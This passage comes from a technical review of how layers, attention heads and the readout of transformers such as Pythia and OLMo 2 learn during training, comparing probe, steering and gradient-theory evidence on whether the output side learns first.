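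This order runs neither from the input layers to the output layers nor the reverse. If OLMo 2 used the same depths as Qwen, copying would depend mainly on upper layers, the gate would need early layers to detect repeated labels, and retrieval would add the middle-layer heads that store each sentence's class. The sequence would be roughly late, early, middle, although the gate also acts on reader heads in the upper layers. Gao and Gao found that different heads fill these roles in different models, so the depths in Qwen may not apply to OLMo 2.

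The dependencies between the skills explain the order better. A model must be able to copy a label before it can retrieve the right one, whichever layers do the copying. Withholding depends more on what training rewards. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, it developed the gate only if the training penalized retrieval when the model should withhold.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a similar sequence in Pythia, and a test on OLMo-1B shows that the same layers can change function during training. The test used sentences in which one name appears twice and the model should not repeat it again. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the second mention, in layers 4 to 7, with one from a sentence without the repetition. At step 1,000, the replacement increased the model's preference for the correct name by 0.04 logits. At the end of training, it reduced that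 preference by 5.1 logits. The original hidden state had gone from slightly hurting the model's performance on this task to strongly helping it, and a single onset date for these layers would not capture that change.

The layers in which a model performs each step can also change during training, after the relevant information appears. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examined how OLMo 2 7B keeps track of facts about several people in a prompt. Early in training, the model began to organize questions by the order in which the prompt mentions the people, instead of by their names. It learned to use this information later, and the layers that perform each step settled last. A skill may therefore be in different layers halfway through training than at the end.

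### Comparing the studies

No two of these studies used the same combination of model, task and measure, so their findings about layer order can't directly confirm or contradict each other.

| Study | Model | Task | Measure | Earliest layer | Untrained baseline | Seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | Sentiment and inference | Layer weights in one combined probe | Last layer at first, probably from random mixing; then the lower half | Yes, but not for the layer weights | 5 training runs |
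| Lee and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B, 32 layers | Fine-tuning for reasoning | Displacement based on CKA | 12–13, within a group from 8 to 14 | No; comparison with the pretrained model | 1 training run |
| Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo 2 1B, 16 layers | Moral meaning from context | Separate probe at each layer | No onset by layer; 8–10 most accurate | Yes | 1 training run, 4 data splits |
| Bernas and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M | Token prediction | Effect of masked activations on the output | No onset by layer; little trend with depth | Not used to date layers | 1 training run per model |
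| Gao and Gao | OLMo 2 1B and 7B | Classification with labels from the prompt | Order in which abilities appear | No onset by layer | No; starts at step 10,000 | 1 training run per size |

Only the BERT study shows how much the results vary between training runs. Its probes found information at similar depths across the five seeds, although the directions they used were almost at right angles between seeds. This suggests that depth may be more repeatable than the exact representation, which is encouraging for studies with a single run. But the evidence comes from one small model, and few researchers can repeat the test on larger ones. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which also relies on one run of each model, notes how expensive it is to retrain even a model with about a billion parameters.

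The gaps between checkpoints may also explain why the OLMo 2 results lack the early shifts in depth found in BERT. All nine BERT tasks moved into the lower half of the network within 1,000 steps. Each step used 256 sentence pairs of at most 512 tokens, so this took no more than 131 million tokens. OLMo 2 1B had trained on about 2 billion tokens by its first checkpoint after initialization. A similar shift could easily be over by then, although the two models learn in different ways and may not reach the same stage after the same amount of text. Pythia's public checkpoints start early enough to look for such a shift, with seven in roughly the first 134 million tokens.

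## Does the model's own readout lead or lag the hidden states?

In Pythia's checkpoints, the last hidden state distinguishes singular from plural subjects before the model's own readout can use the difference for subject-verb agreement. This contradicts the strongest version of output-first order, in which the readout is ready before any hidden layer. It doesn't rule out late hidden layers learning before early ones, because the readout is separate from those layers.

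### Why a probe can't test the readout

A model's choice between "is" and "are" depends on one direction in its last hidden state, the readout row for "are" minus the row for "is". If the readout learns the right direction early, the model should choose correctly as soon as that hidden state distinguishes singular from plural subjects.

A probe on the last hidden state can't show whether the model's readout can separate two classes, because the probe learns its own direction from the labels, while the model has to use the direction its readout has at that checkpoint. Suppose the last hidden state is $(1, 1)$ after a plural subject and $(1, -1)$ after a singular one. A probe can separate the two perfectly by the second entry. But if the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is" equals $(0.5, 0)$, then "are" scores 0.5 higher than "is" in both cases, so the model always chooses "are" and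 is right half the time.

Changing either the readout or the hidden states could fix this. The readout's row difference could become $(0.1, 1)$, which gives margins of 1.1 for the plural and −0.9 for the singular. Or the readout could stay the same while the layers below change the hidden states to $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which gives margins of 0.5 and −0.5. A gap between probe and output therefore shows that the readout and the hidden states don't match yet, but not which of them still has to change.

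He and colleagues split the change in a token's logit between two checkpoints into three parts. Let $h$ be the last hidden state and $w$ the token's readout row at the first checkpoint, and let $h'$ and $w'$ be the same two vectors at the second. Then

$$h' \cdot w' - h \cdot w = (h' - h) \cdot w + h \cdot (w' - w) + (h' - h) \cdot (w' - w).$$

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. Applying the readout from one checkpoint to the hidden states from another isolates the readout's part. If a later readout gets the right answer from an early hidden state, that state already contained the information in a usable form, and the native readout (the one from the same checkpoint) failed to extract it.

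### When the readout changes

He and colleagues also tracked the readout's own development in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B and in OLMo 2 7B, with 32 checkpoints of each. The readout has too many rows to follow individually, so they fit a sparse dictionary that rebuilds every row at every checkpoint from a small number of shared directions, called features. Apart from a constant, the rebuilt row for token $v$ at checkpoint $t$ is

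$$\hat{x}_v^{(t)} = \sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)} D_f^{(t)},$$

where $D_f^{(t)}$ is the direction of feature $f$ at that checkpoint and $a_{v,f}^{(t)}$ is the token's weight on it. The weight is either zero or a value that stays the same across checkpoints, while the direction and its length can change. This makes it possible to follow one feature through the whole of training. Dictionaries fitted to each checkpoint separately would number their features differently, and matching them up afterwards is unreliable.

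Combining six measures, including how far the features rotate and how much their lengths change, shows when the readout changed most. In all three Pythia models, these changes coincided most strongly between steps 512 and about 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training. The choice of dictionary hardly mattered, since this period was strongest in 20 of 21 fits. In OLMo 2 7B, the changes coincided most strongly between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but this period didn't stand out clearly from chance.

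The readout also organizes words by meaning early. By step 1,000 of Pythia-160M's training, probes on the readout's rows could recognize all 35 word categories that He and colleagues tested, and 19 of them had their onset at step 256. But rows for animals can all point in similar directions before the model's hidden states use those directions to predict animals, so this organization doesn't make the readout ready in the sense that output-first order requires.

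### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

The clearest gap between hidden states and output is in Pythia-6.9B. He et al. tested it on 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", built from 20 nouns in singular and plural form. By step 512, a probe on the last hidden state identified the subject's number with accuracy close to its ceiling, while the model's own readout was still at chance (50%). A simpler probe, limited to a single direction fitted by another method, scored 93% at this step and 60% before training, so most of its above-chance accuracy came from training.

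The model's own readout had improved by step 1,000, the next public checkpoint, so the delay was short, somewhere between a few steps and several hundred.

This contradicts the idea that the readout was ready first, but it doesn't show that the readout alone caused the delay. He and colleagues also applied readouts from other checkpoints, excluding the final one, to the step-512 hidden states, and even the best performed at chance. The hidden states contained the distinction, but along a direction that none of those readouts used to separate the two verbs. The hidden states probably had to change too before the model could express the distinction.

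The gap isn't universal either. In the same model, the probe and the output improved together for reflexives such as "herself" and "himself". Between steps 512 and 2,000, the probe rose from 63% to 85% and the output from 48% to 90%.

Pythia-1B provides more direct evidence that the readout can limit a model's accuracy. At step 1,000, the model chose the right verb for 80% of the prompts with its own readout, and for 92.5% when the readout from the end of training was applied to the same hidden states. The difference is 40 of 320 prompts, although the prompts aren't independent because they reuse a small set of nouns.

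By step 1,000, the native readout was already using some, but not all, of the subject-number information that could be read from the hidden states. He and colleagues identified the eight features that contribute most to the agreement decision in the final readout. When they removed these directions from the step-1,000 hidden states, the native readout's accuracy fell from 78% to 50% on a held-out half of the prompts, although the edit removed at most 1% of each hidden state's length.

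### What the rotation tests

The final readout's advantage on Pythia-1B could come from two sources. Its rows could be better arranged relative to one another, for example with singular and plural verbs more clearly separated. Or they could point in directions that better suit the hidden states, even if their relative arrangement is much the same.

To distinguish these, He and colleagues rotated the final readout until it matched the native one as closely as possible. The method, called Procrustes alignment, finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimizes

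$$\lVert W_{\text{final}}\, Q - W_{\text{native}} \rVert_F$$

after centering the rows. An orthogonal matrix can only rotate or reflect, so every distance and angle between rows stays the same. An advantage that comes from the arrangement alone should survive this, and one that depends on where the rows point need not.

Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 56.6%. Matching only the overall scale or the row lengths had almost no effect, so the effect came from orientation. In the two-entry example, if the final readout were just the native one rotated by 90 degrees, its rows would have the same arrangement. Rotating it back would recover the native readout and its mistakes.

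The rotated readout did even worse than the native one, which scored 80%. This is possible because the rotation has to fit the whole vocabulary at once. It can bring the two readouts close together overall and still leave the difference between "are" and "is" pointing the wrong way.

The result limits what we can conclude from the swap, but it doesn't remove the evidence for a lag. Both readouts come from the same training run, so the final readout's advantage may depend on orientation because the early readout still had to learn to turn toward the directions that the hidden states use. If the readouts came from separately trained models, their orientations would be arbitrary and such an advantage would mean little. The swap also combines the final readout with the early checkpoint's normalization, which rescales each entry of the hidden state before the readout is applied. The final readout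 developed alongside a different rescaling, so the 92.5% doesn't measure how well a readout fully adapted to those early states would do.

### How large is the lag on ordinary text?

He and colleagues repeated the swaps with next-token prediction on Wikipedia text in nine languages. Applying the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats, which looks like a very large lag. For hidden states from step 512, the reduction was 0.15 nats.

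The average is misleading for a model trained mostly on English, because English made up only 2.3% of the scored tokens. On the English text, swapping in the step-1,000 readout made predictions from the step-256 states 0.73 nats worse. The best readout for those states came from step 512 and improved predictions by only 0.05 nats. From step 1,000 on, no swap clearly improved the English predictions. The readout's lag was therefore brief and small in English, and much larger in languages that were rare in training.

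The lag also depends on the readout's learning rate. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in this rate, which was a quarter of, equal to or four times the usual value. They compared how well a probe and the model itself predicted the next token's frequency class (common or rare). The probe's early advantage was larger when the readout learned more slowly. This advantage disappeared by step 1,024 at the usual and fast rates, and by step 2,048 at the slow rate.

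Swapping readouts between checkpoints gave the same order. In the slow-readout run, the step-256 hidden states did best with the readout from step 512, which lowered the loss by 0.91 nats. In the fast-readout run, every checkpoint did best with its own readout. At the usual rate, a later readout lowered the loss by at most 0.05 nats, so the ordinary small model had little lag by this measure. All the runs finished with losses within 0.06 nats of each other.

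The runs that varied the readout's learning rate are the best causal evidence that how fast the readout learns affects when a model's output can reflect what its hidden states contain. But there was only one run per setting, and the readout has about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the error signal that reaches the layers below, so the hidden states differed between the runs too.

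### Readable before causally used

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared when information becomes readable with when it starts to affect the output. The study covers six Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. It uses four kinds of task, including prompts with distracting cues and prompts where the right answer goes against what the model would normally expect. Each combination of model, checkpoint and task has three measurements:

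1. A probe tries to read the answer from the hidden state at one layer.
2. The model's own answer score, the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit, serves as a second classifier.
3. An intervention called steering adds a vector of length 1 to the hidden state, in the direction the probe learned. Xun compares the change in the answer score with the effect of random vectors of the same length.

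The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size from step 1,000 on. The models' own scores took much longer to become informative. In the 12B model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the final checkpoint, the only one where it passed 0.9. In the 1B model, it levelled off near 0.71. In the largest models, the scores therefore lagged the probes by tens of thousands of steps, far longer than for subject-verb agreement.

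Steering toward the answer had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, its effect was within two standard deviations of that of the random vectors. In four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering slightly lowered the answer's score. In the fifth, the 12B model at step 8,000, steering raised the score, but this effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 comparisons would fall outside this range by chance, so five exceptions are weak evidence of any effect.

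Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it becomes causal, but the evidence for this order has several weaknesses. Xun took no measurement at step 0, so some of the information may have been readable before training. Steering never became reliably effective, so we can't date the start of causal use or measure the lag. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases of one pattern, but that pattern includes only cases whose milestones occurred in a standard order. Tests of both preregistered hypotheses, about how the onset changes with model size and during training, were inconclusive. A replication on two OLMo 2 models found weaker effects in the same direction, and Xun rates the replication as weak.

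Failed steering also isn't evidence that the model ignores the information. A push of length 1 may be too small. Xun tried several strengths and found no effect at any, but in the two largest models, measurement noise would have hidden even an effect as large as the largest in the study. The model may also use the information along a different direction from the one the probe learned.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) got a different result with much stronger steering in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They gave Pythia models a list of six entities, each with its own task, followed by distracting text and a question about one of them. When the model answered incorrectly, they pushed its hidden state from the wrong answer toward the right one, along a direction taken from a probe's weights. The push was half as long as the hidden state. In Pythia-1.4B, it corrected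 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of training. A push of the same length in a random direction corrected only 12 errors at step 8,000.

So for this task, a probe's direction could control the output well before the end of training. The two studies don't directly conflict, because the tasks differ from Xun's and the researchers steered at different layers at different checkpoints. But their different results show that the choice of intervention strongly affects when a direction appears to gain causal influence. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the answer, but it doesn't prove that the unmodified model relies on that direction.

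### Errors that a probe gets right

Ravulapalli and Chadha also counted how often a probe found the right answer when the model didn't. They tested Pythia-1.4B on 400 prompts at each of four checkpoints. The last column gives the errors for which the probe was right and the model assigned the right answer a probability of at least one in six among the six tasks in the prompt.

| Step | Model errors | Probe correct | Probe correct and model probability at least 1/6 |
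| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) | 11 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) | 10 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) | 22 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) | 78 |

The early figures are only a little better than choosing at random among the six tasks, which would be right 17% of the time. As training continued, the probe improved much faster than the model. The gap between them was largest at the end, unlike for subject-verb agreement, where the model's output soon caught up with the probe.

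Some of the readout's apparent failure to use information in the last hidden state may come from the late hidden layers, which didn't keep the answer in an easily readable form. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, and the answer was often easier to read before the last layer. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer was 32 percentage points less accurate than one on the best layer.

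The readout can retain the information needed for the right answer even when the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two classes, 0 and 1. The hidden state is the number of the correct class, $Z$, and the two logits are $0$ and $Z - 2$. The second logit is always negative, so the model always predicts class 0. A probe on the hidden state is right every time the model is wrong. But the logits also contain the answer, because the second logit is −2 for class 0 and −1 for class 1. Adding 1.5 to the second logit would correct every error.

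One test for a real loss of information compared two classifiers on prompts with new wording, one trained on the last hidden state and the other on the logits of the 25 possible answers. On prompts the fully trained model got wrong, the hidden-state classifier was right 14% of the time and the logit classifier 18%. Their losses did not differ significantly. If the readout were discarding the answer, the hidden-state classifier should have done better. With only 20 training examples per class, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

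### Detecting a repeated name without using it

*Detection Without Suppression* shows that information can be readable from a model's hidden states without helping the model predict the right word. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Early in training, many models instead prefer the repeated name, so their accuracy dips below chance. The paper found this dip in 15 training runs from two model families. During the dip, a probe at the second "John" in Pythia-160M detected the repetition with 99% accuracy, but the model chose the right name only 41% of the time.

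The same probe reached about 89% at random initialization, so only part of its 99% accuracy came from training. Random attention may be enough to carry some information about the first "John" to the second, much as it may help sentiment probes in an untrained BERT. Training cut the probe's error from roughly 11% to 1%, but most of the gap between probe and output would exist without training.

*Copying Before Suppression* reports that in Pythia-160M, as in OLMo-1B, the hidden state at the repeated name first hurt the model's performance and later helped it. At step 2,000, replacing this state in layers 3 to 5 with one from a prompt without the repetition raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 0.95, enough to make the model prefer "Mary" on average. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered this difference by 4.12. Using a random vector of the same length had almost identical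 effects, so the early benefit came from removing the original hidden state rather than from anything in its replacement.

This is probably because the model learns to copy names before it learns which name to reject. At step 2,000, a group of attention heads promotes the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with their average on prompts without a repeated name increased the model's preference for "Mary" by 0.80 logits. Changing the name these heads read at the first "John" made them promote the new name instead, which is good evidence that they copy the name they read.

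In the trained model, a head in layer 8 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. The head gave that position less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Replacing what the model stores there could therefore improve its answer early in training, when the repetition mainly strengthens the wrong name, and worsen it later, when the head relies on the repetition to suppress that name. Because the replacement changes everything stored at that position, it can't show exactly which information strengthened the wrong answer early on.

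To test the suppressing head's role, the researchers copied its final weights into the step-2,000 model and left everything else unchanged. The model then chose the right name on 69% of prompts, up from 32%. The step-2,000 readout could therefore already express the right preference on most prompts once one attention head in a hidden layer worked properly. In this case, much of the delay between the information becoming readable and the model expressing it came from the hidden layers.

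### Does a lagging readout contradict output-first order?

These results contradict only the strongest form of output-first learning, in which the readout learns before the hidden layers, and the best evidence comes from one grammatical task in one family of models. They don't show whether late hidden layers become useful before early ones. He et al. probed only the last hidden state, so at step 512 the information about whether the subject was singular or plural could have come from the last few layers or from an early one.

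A weaker output-first order is therefore possible even if the readout lags. The last few hidden layers might first learn to separate singular from plural subjects, the readout might then learn to use that difference, and the early layers might improve last. Billa's finding of hidden learning in small transformers doesn't settle whether layers learn in this order either.

The readout could also be one of the first parts of the network to change, even if it starts working later. In Pythia, the readout's weights changed most in the interval ending at step 256 or 512, depending on the model, before the 6.9B model's output showed any sign of subject-verb agreement. Theories in which the output map learns first may describe this early change. We don't know whether the readout changed before the other layers, because He and colleagues didn't measure how quickly those layers' weights changed.

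## Why might the output side learn first?

Several theories predict that the output side of a network learns before the layers that feed it. They share the idea that a layer learns from an error signal that comes through the layers above it, and that this signal may contain little useful information until those layers have learned something. This is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and two classes.

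### The gradient in a two-layer network

Let the hidden state be $h = Wx$ and the logit be $z = a \cdot h$, where $a$ is the readout. The predicted probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the label $y$ is 0 or 1. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z$ is $p - y$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_a = (p - y)\,h, \qquad \nabla_W = (p - y)\,a\,x^\top.$$

Every column of $W$'s gradient is a multiple of the readout $a$, so updates to $W$ can move the hidden state $h$ only along $a$. Suppose $a = (1, 0)$, but the second entry of $h$ separates the classes better than the first. The next update to $W$ changes only the first entry of $h$. The hidden layer can't improve the second entry until the readout gives it a nonzero weight. The readout can learn to do this because its own gradient depends on every entry of $h$.

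With single numbers in place of vectors, we can follow the first two steps by hand. Let $x = y = 1$, with $W = 0.5$, $a = 0$ and a step size of 1:

| | $a$ | $W$ | $p$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After step 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.531 |
| After step 2 | 0.484 | 0.617 | 0.574 |

At the start, $p - y = -0.5$. The gradient for the readout $a$ is $-0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.25$, so $a$ rises to 0.25. The gradient for $W$ is $-0.5 \times 0 = 0$, so $W$ does not change. $W$ begins to change one step after the readout, when $a$ is no longer zero. In that second step, $p - y$ is about $-0.469$, so $W$ rises by $0.469 \times 0.25$ to about 0.617.

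But this order comes entirely from the starting values. If $W = 0$ and $a = 0.5$, then $W$ moves to 0.25 while $a$ stays at 0.5, and $a$ moves to 0.617 one step later. If both start at 0.5, they stay equal. Adding layers doesn't favor the output side either. In a longer chain of single numbers, each weight's gradient is the product of the error, the input and all the other weights, so the smallest weight gets the largest gradient whatever its position. The simple model that Li, Agrawal and colleagues analyzed has a similar symmetry, since its features and readout always grow together.

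Real networks usually start with random, non-zero weights in every layer, so both sides can learn from the start. The output side would learn first only if the two sides differed in some other way. One possible difference is that random hidden states already contain usable information, as the untrained network on MNIST showed, so a readout can improve immediately. But a random readout doesn't hinder the hidden layer much, because the hidden layer can learn to produce states that suit the readout's random directions. Attention provides a better reason to expect the output side to learn first.

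### Attention needs something to select

An attention head takes a weighted average over positions. Suppose that a head would add $v_t$ to the correct answer's logit if it attended only to position $t$. With attention weights $\alpha_t$, it adds $z = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. The weights come from a softmax over scores $s_t$, so

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_t\,(v_t - z).$$

If every position would contribute the same amount, this derivative is zero everywhere, and the head gets no signal about where to attend. For example, with equal attention on three positions and $v = (0, 0, 0)$, all three derivatives are zero. If the head can already turn the token at the second position into the right answer, so that $v = (0, 0.9, 0)$, then $z = 0.3$ and the derivatives are $-0.1$, $0.2$ and $-0.1$. Training will then shift attention to the second position.

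With random weights, the contributions differ between positions, so a single sequence gives a non-zero gradient. But those differences don't consistently favor the right position, and they largely cancel out over many sequences.

### Freezing parts of an induction circuit

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, tested this dependence by freezing different parts of a small transformer trained on sequences of 256 characters. For most characters, the next one is drawn using pair frequencies from Shakespeare's text, which are the same in every sequence. But a few "trigger" characters are always followed by the same character within a sequence, and that character changes between sequences. For example, "k" might always come after "a" in one sequence. The model has no basis for predicting "k" after the first "a", but it should predict "k" after every later one.

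A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a pair of attention heads:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer records, at each position, which character came just before.
2. An induction head in the second layer looks for a position whose recorded character matches the current one, and copies the character it finds there.

When the model reads "a" again, the induction head finds the earlier "k", because that position holds a record of "a". When every sequence used the same triggers, an ordinary two-layer transformer predicted over 99% of the repeated outputs correctly, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

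For the freezing experiment, Bietti and colleagues used a simpler version of the model and trained it only on the characters that follow repeated triggers. They froze the embeddings, the readout and several other matrices at their random starting values, and trained three matrices. The second layer's output matrix turns the attended character into a prediction. The second layer's key-query matrix determines where the induction head attends, and the first layer's determines where the previous-token head attends.

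They froze different combinations of these matrices until iteration 300 and tracked whether each one had stored the right pairs of characters or positions. The key-query matrices learned nothing unless the output matrix had learned first. The output matrix could learn the right pairs on its own, even while attention was spread almost evenly over the sequence. The second layer's key-query matrix was easier to learn with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's was with the second's frozen, although training them together seemed to help.

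The output matrix can learn without selective attention because the right answer leaves a trace in the average of the whole sequence. With fixed readout vectors $u_k$, the gradient for a matrix that maps an input $x$ to predictions is

$$\nabla = \sum_k P(y = k)\, u_k\, (\hat\mu_k - \mu_k)^\top.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average input when the answer is $k$, and $\hat\mu_k$ is the average input weighted by the probability that the model gives to $k$. If the answer is "k", "k" must have appeared earlier in the sequence, while the other characters are about as common as usual. The difference between the two averages therefore points mostly toward the embedding of "k", and gradient descent makes that embedding raise the score of "k". Predictions are still poor, because the model raises the score of every character in the sequence. But attending to the right position now raises the correct character's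 score, which gives the second layer's attention a signal to learn from.

The same reasoning explains why the induction head's key-query matrix learns before the previous-token head's. Before training, the previous-token head records an average of all earlier characters. That average includes the character just before, so the induction head can already find a weak match. But a more precise record doesn't help the induction head find the right position until it uses that record to decide where to attend.

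Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps can build the circuit, training first the output matrix, then second-layer attention, then first-layer attention. The proof assumes a single trigger, uniform character frequencies, unlimited data and a hidden state wide enough for random embeddings to be almost orthogonal. It also fixes the order in advance, so it doesn't show that ordinary training follows that order. The evidence that the output matrix has to come first comes from the freezing experiment. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices together, along with a feed-forward layer, the output matrix also seemed to improve quickly, and the full circuit took longer.

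The readout stays random in this model, so the result can't support the idea that the readout learns first. It concerns two hidden layers, so it is compatible with the readout lag in Pythia.

### Second-layer attention before first-layer attention

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues found the same order between layers in a related task (*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, 2024). Each training sequence comes from a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The transition probabilities differ between sequences, so the model has to estimate them from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. A previous-token head and an induction head can do this too, if the induction head counts all the matches.

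For their proof, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to two sets of weights. The first layer has a weight $v_j$ for each distance, where $v_1$ applies to the current token and $v_2$ to the one before. The second layer has a matrix that scores each pair of states. In the ideal solution, only $v_2$ is non-zero and each state matches only itself.

When the weights start out constant, the first gradient step moves the second layer in the right direction, with an update about four times as large for matching states as for different ones. The first layer's update is largest for the current token, which is the wrong one. For a sequence of ten tokens, the main term of this update is proportional to 55 for the current token, 45 for the one before and 36 for the one before that. $v_2$ becomes the largest weight only after the second step. At the start, the second layer gives every pair of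 states the same score, so the match doesn't depend on which earlier state the first layer supplies.

This proof about gradients covers only a very small model with two states, a simplified loss and constant starting weights. The model's output is a count of the tokens that the second layer attends to, so there is no output matrix or readout to learn. For full two-layer transformers, Edelman and colleagues say that the evidence is "not so clear", partly because the second layer's attention depends on what the first layer supplies. The second layer's weights could be close to their final values while its attention still looks completely different from its final pattern. Similarly, a late layer can look unsettled in CKA because of changes in earlier layers.

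The full transformers also spent a long time on a simpler strategy, predicting each state by how often it had appeared in the sequence so far. The reduced model uses this strategy when its second layer still treats all states alike while its first layer favors the current token. Edelman and colleagues therefore suggest that a slow second layer pushes the first toward the simpler strategy. When they changed the data so that these frequencies no longer helped prediction, transformers learned much faster. This supports the claim that the simpler strategy delays learning, but it doesn't show which layer caused the delay.

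### Proving that attention can't go first

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, went further and proved that one attention-first training plan fails. Their main task is to decide whether a string contains a particular target symbol, such as "g". The model isn't told which of the $d$ symbols is the target, and half of the strings contain it. It has one attention layer and computes

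$$f = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the share of attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that symbol's output weight. In the ideal solution, the target has an output weight of 2, all the others have 0, and attention goes entirely to the target whenever it appears. The output is then 1 for strings that contain the target and $-1$ for the rest.

The derivative of $f$ with respect to symbol $i$'s attention score is $\gamma_i(\beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j \gamma_j)$, the same expression as for the attention head above. If all the output weights are equal, attention gets no signal. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove two main results about the order of training:

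1. Starting from uniform attention, one gradient step on attention followed by any amount of output training fails for at least one target symbol. This holds for any step size and any initial output weights that don't depend on the target.
2. Starting from zero weights, one step on the output, one step on attention and then further output training can bring the loss as close to zero as desired for every target.

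Both proofs use squared loss. They merge the key and query matrices into the attention scores, and the attention layer's value matrix and the readout into the output weights. The theorems therefore don't show whether the value matrix or the readout learns first.

They also don't cover ordinary training, in which both parts change at every step. Han and Ghoshdastidar only observed the order there. In one run with 50 symbols, the output weights separated first, and attention had barely begun to favor the target at step 31. They tested several other tasks as well, with 50 random seeds each. These are the average test accuracies for four of them, starting from random weights:

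| Training plan | Target present | In-context bigrams | Both of two targets | Even pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both together | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Attention only | 50% | 2% | 94% | 51% |
| Output only | 86% | 16% | 75% | 50% |
| Attention, then output | 76% | 26% | 91% | 50% |
| Output, then attention | 100% | 100% | 87% | 50% |
| Output, attention, output | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

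The in-context bigram task is a simplified version of the one in *Birth of a Transformer*, with the first attention layer already in place. On this task and the target task, one output step followed by one attention step was enough for perfect accuracy, while training attention first did much worse.

The task with two targets, where a string counts as positive only if it contains both, is a partial exception. Training attention alone did about as well on it as the three-step plan. One head can't solve this task, so the model has four. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that, with random output weights, some of these heads favor a target from the start, and their attention gets a useful signal straight away. If that is right, the order of training should matter less in large transformers, which have many heads in every layer.

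The even pairs task is a weaker exception. A string of "a"s and "b"s is positive if "ab" and "ba" together occur an even number of times. In joint training, the output led only briefly. Attention then grew as fast as the output did and reached its final state sooner.

The result also does not extend to every kind of network. Han and Ghoshdastidar point to earlier theory showing that shallow feedforward networks can learn some tasks in the opposite order, by taking one training step on the input layer and then training the output layer. The case for output-first learning is therefore stronger for attention than for neural networks in general.

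### A classifier that confines the embeddings

In modular addition, the readout might also determine which directions the embeddings can move in. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studied a small feedforward network that adds two numbers modulo 97. After training, the number embeddings and the rows of the readout both lie on circles in two dimensions, even though the network has 97 classes.

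Tan and colleagues start from the error signal at the last hidden state, which is always a combination of the readout's rows. If those rows lie in a plane, so does the error signal. They then assume that the hidden state for the numbers $i$ and $j$ is approximately $A(e_i + e_j)$, where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings and $A$ is a fixed matrix. Under this assumption, the loss can move the embeddings only within a two-dimensional subspace, and weight decay gradually shrinks whatever lies outside it.

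The claim about the error signal holds exactly for any linear readout with cross-entropy loss. The claim about the embeddings depends on the additive approximation, which Tan and colleagues intend to describe the network late in training. The approximation may not describe the network well during the period when the output side would learn before the input side.

The claim that the readout reaches the plane first rests on earlier experiments on modular addition rather than on a proof. In those experiments, the last layer's geometry typically became organized before the embeddings did. The gradient formula doesn't determine which comes first, because it restricts the readout in the same way as it restricts the hidden states. The gradient of each readout row is a combination of hidden states, so if the hidden states lay in a plane first, the loss could move the readout only within that plane.

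Tan and colleagues suggest that the readout moves first because its gradients are dense. Every training example changes every row of the readout, while a number's embedding changes only when that number is in the input, as it is in 193 of the 9,409 possible pairs (about 2%). But dense gradients aren't necessarily strong. At the start, each class has a probability of about 1/97, so an example's gradient for each wrong class's row is only about a hundredth as large as for the correct class's row. Adam's gradient rescaling could also change how far each layer moves.

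The confinement would probably be much weaker in a language model. A readout with tens of thousands of rows and a few thousand dimensions can span the whole hidden space, and if it does, the formula doesn't rule out any direction. The confinement would matter only if a few directions dominated the readout.

### Abandoning a shortcut from the output backward

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, make a different kind of claim, that the output layers stop relying on a shortcut before the input layers do. They added colored borders to CIFAR-10 images, and the border color matched the class in 95% of the training images. A network can classify most of these images by their borders, but it has to learn the objects to do well on images without borders.

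According to their theory, weight decay gradually moves the network from a shortcut solution with large weights to a better one with smaller weights. The time that layer $\ell$ takes to leave the shortcut is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\,(\lambda + \alpha_\ell \kappa_\ell)} \log \frac{V_\ell^{\text{shortcut}}}{V_\ell^{\text{better}}},$$

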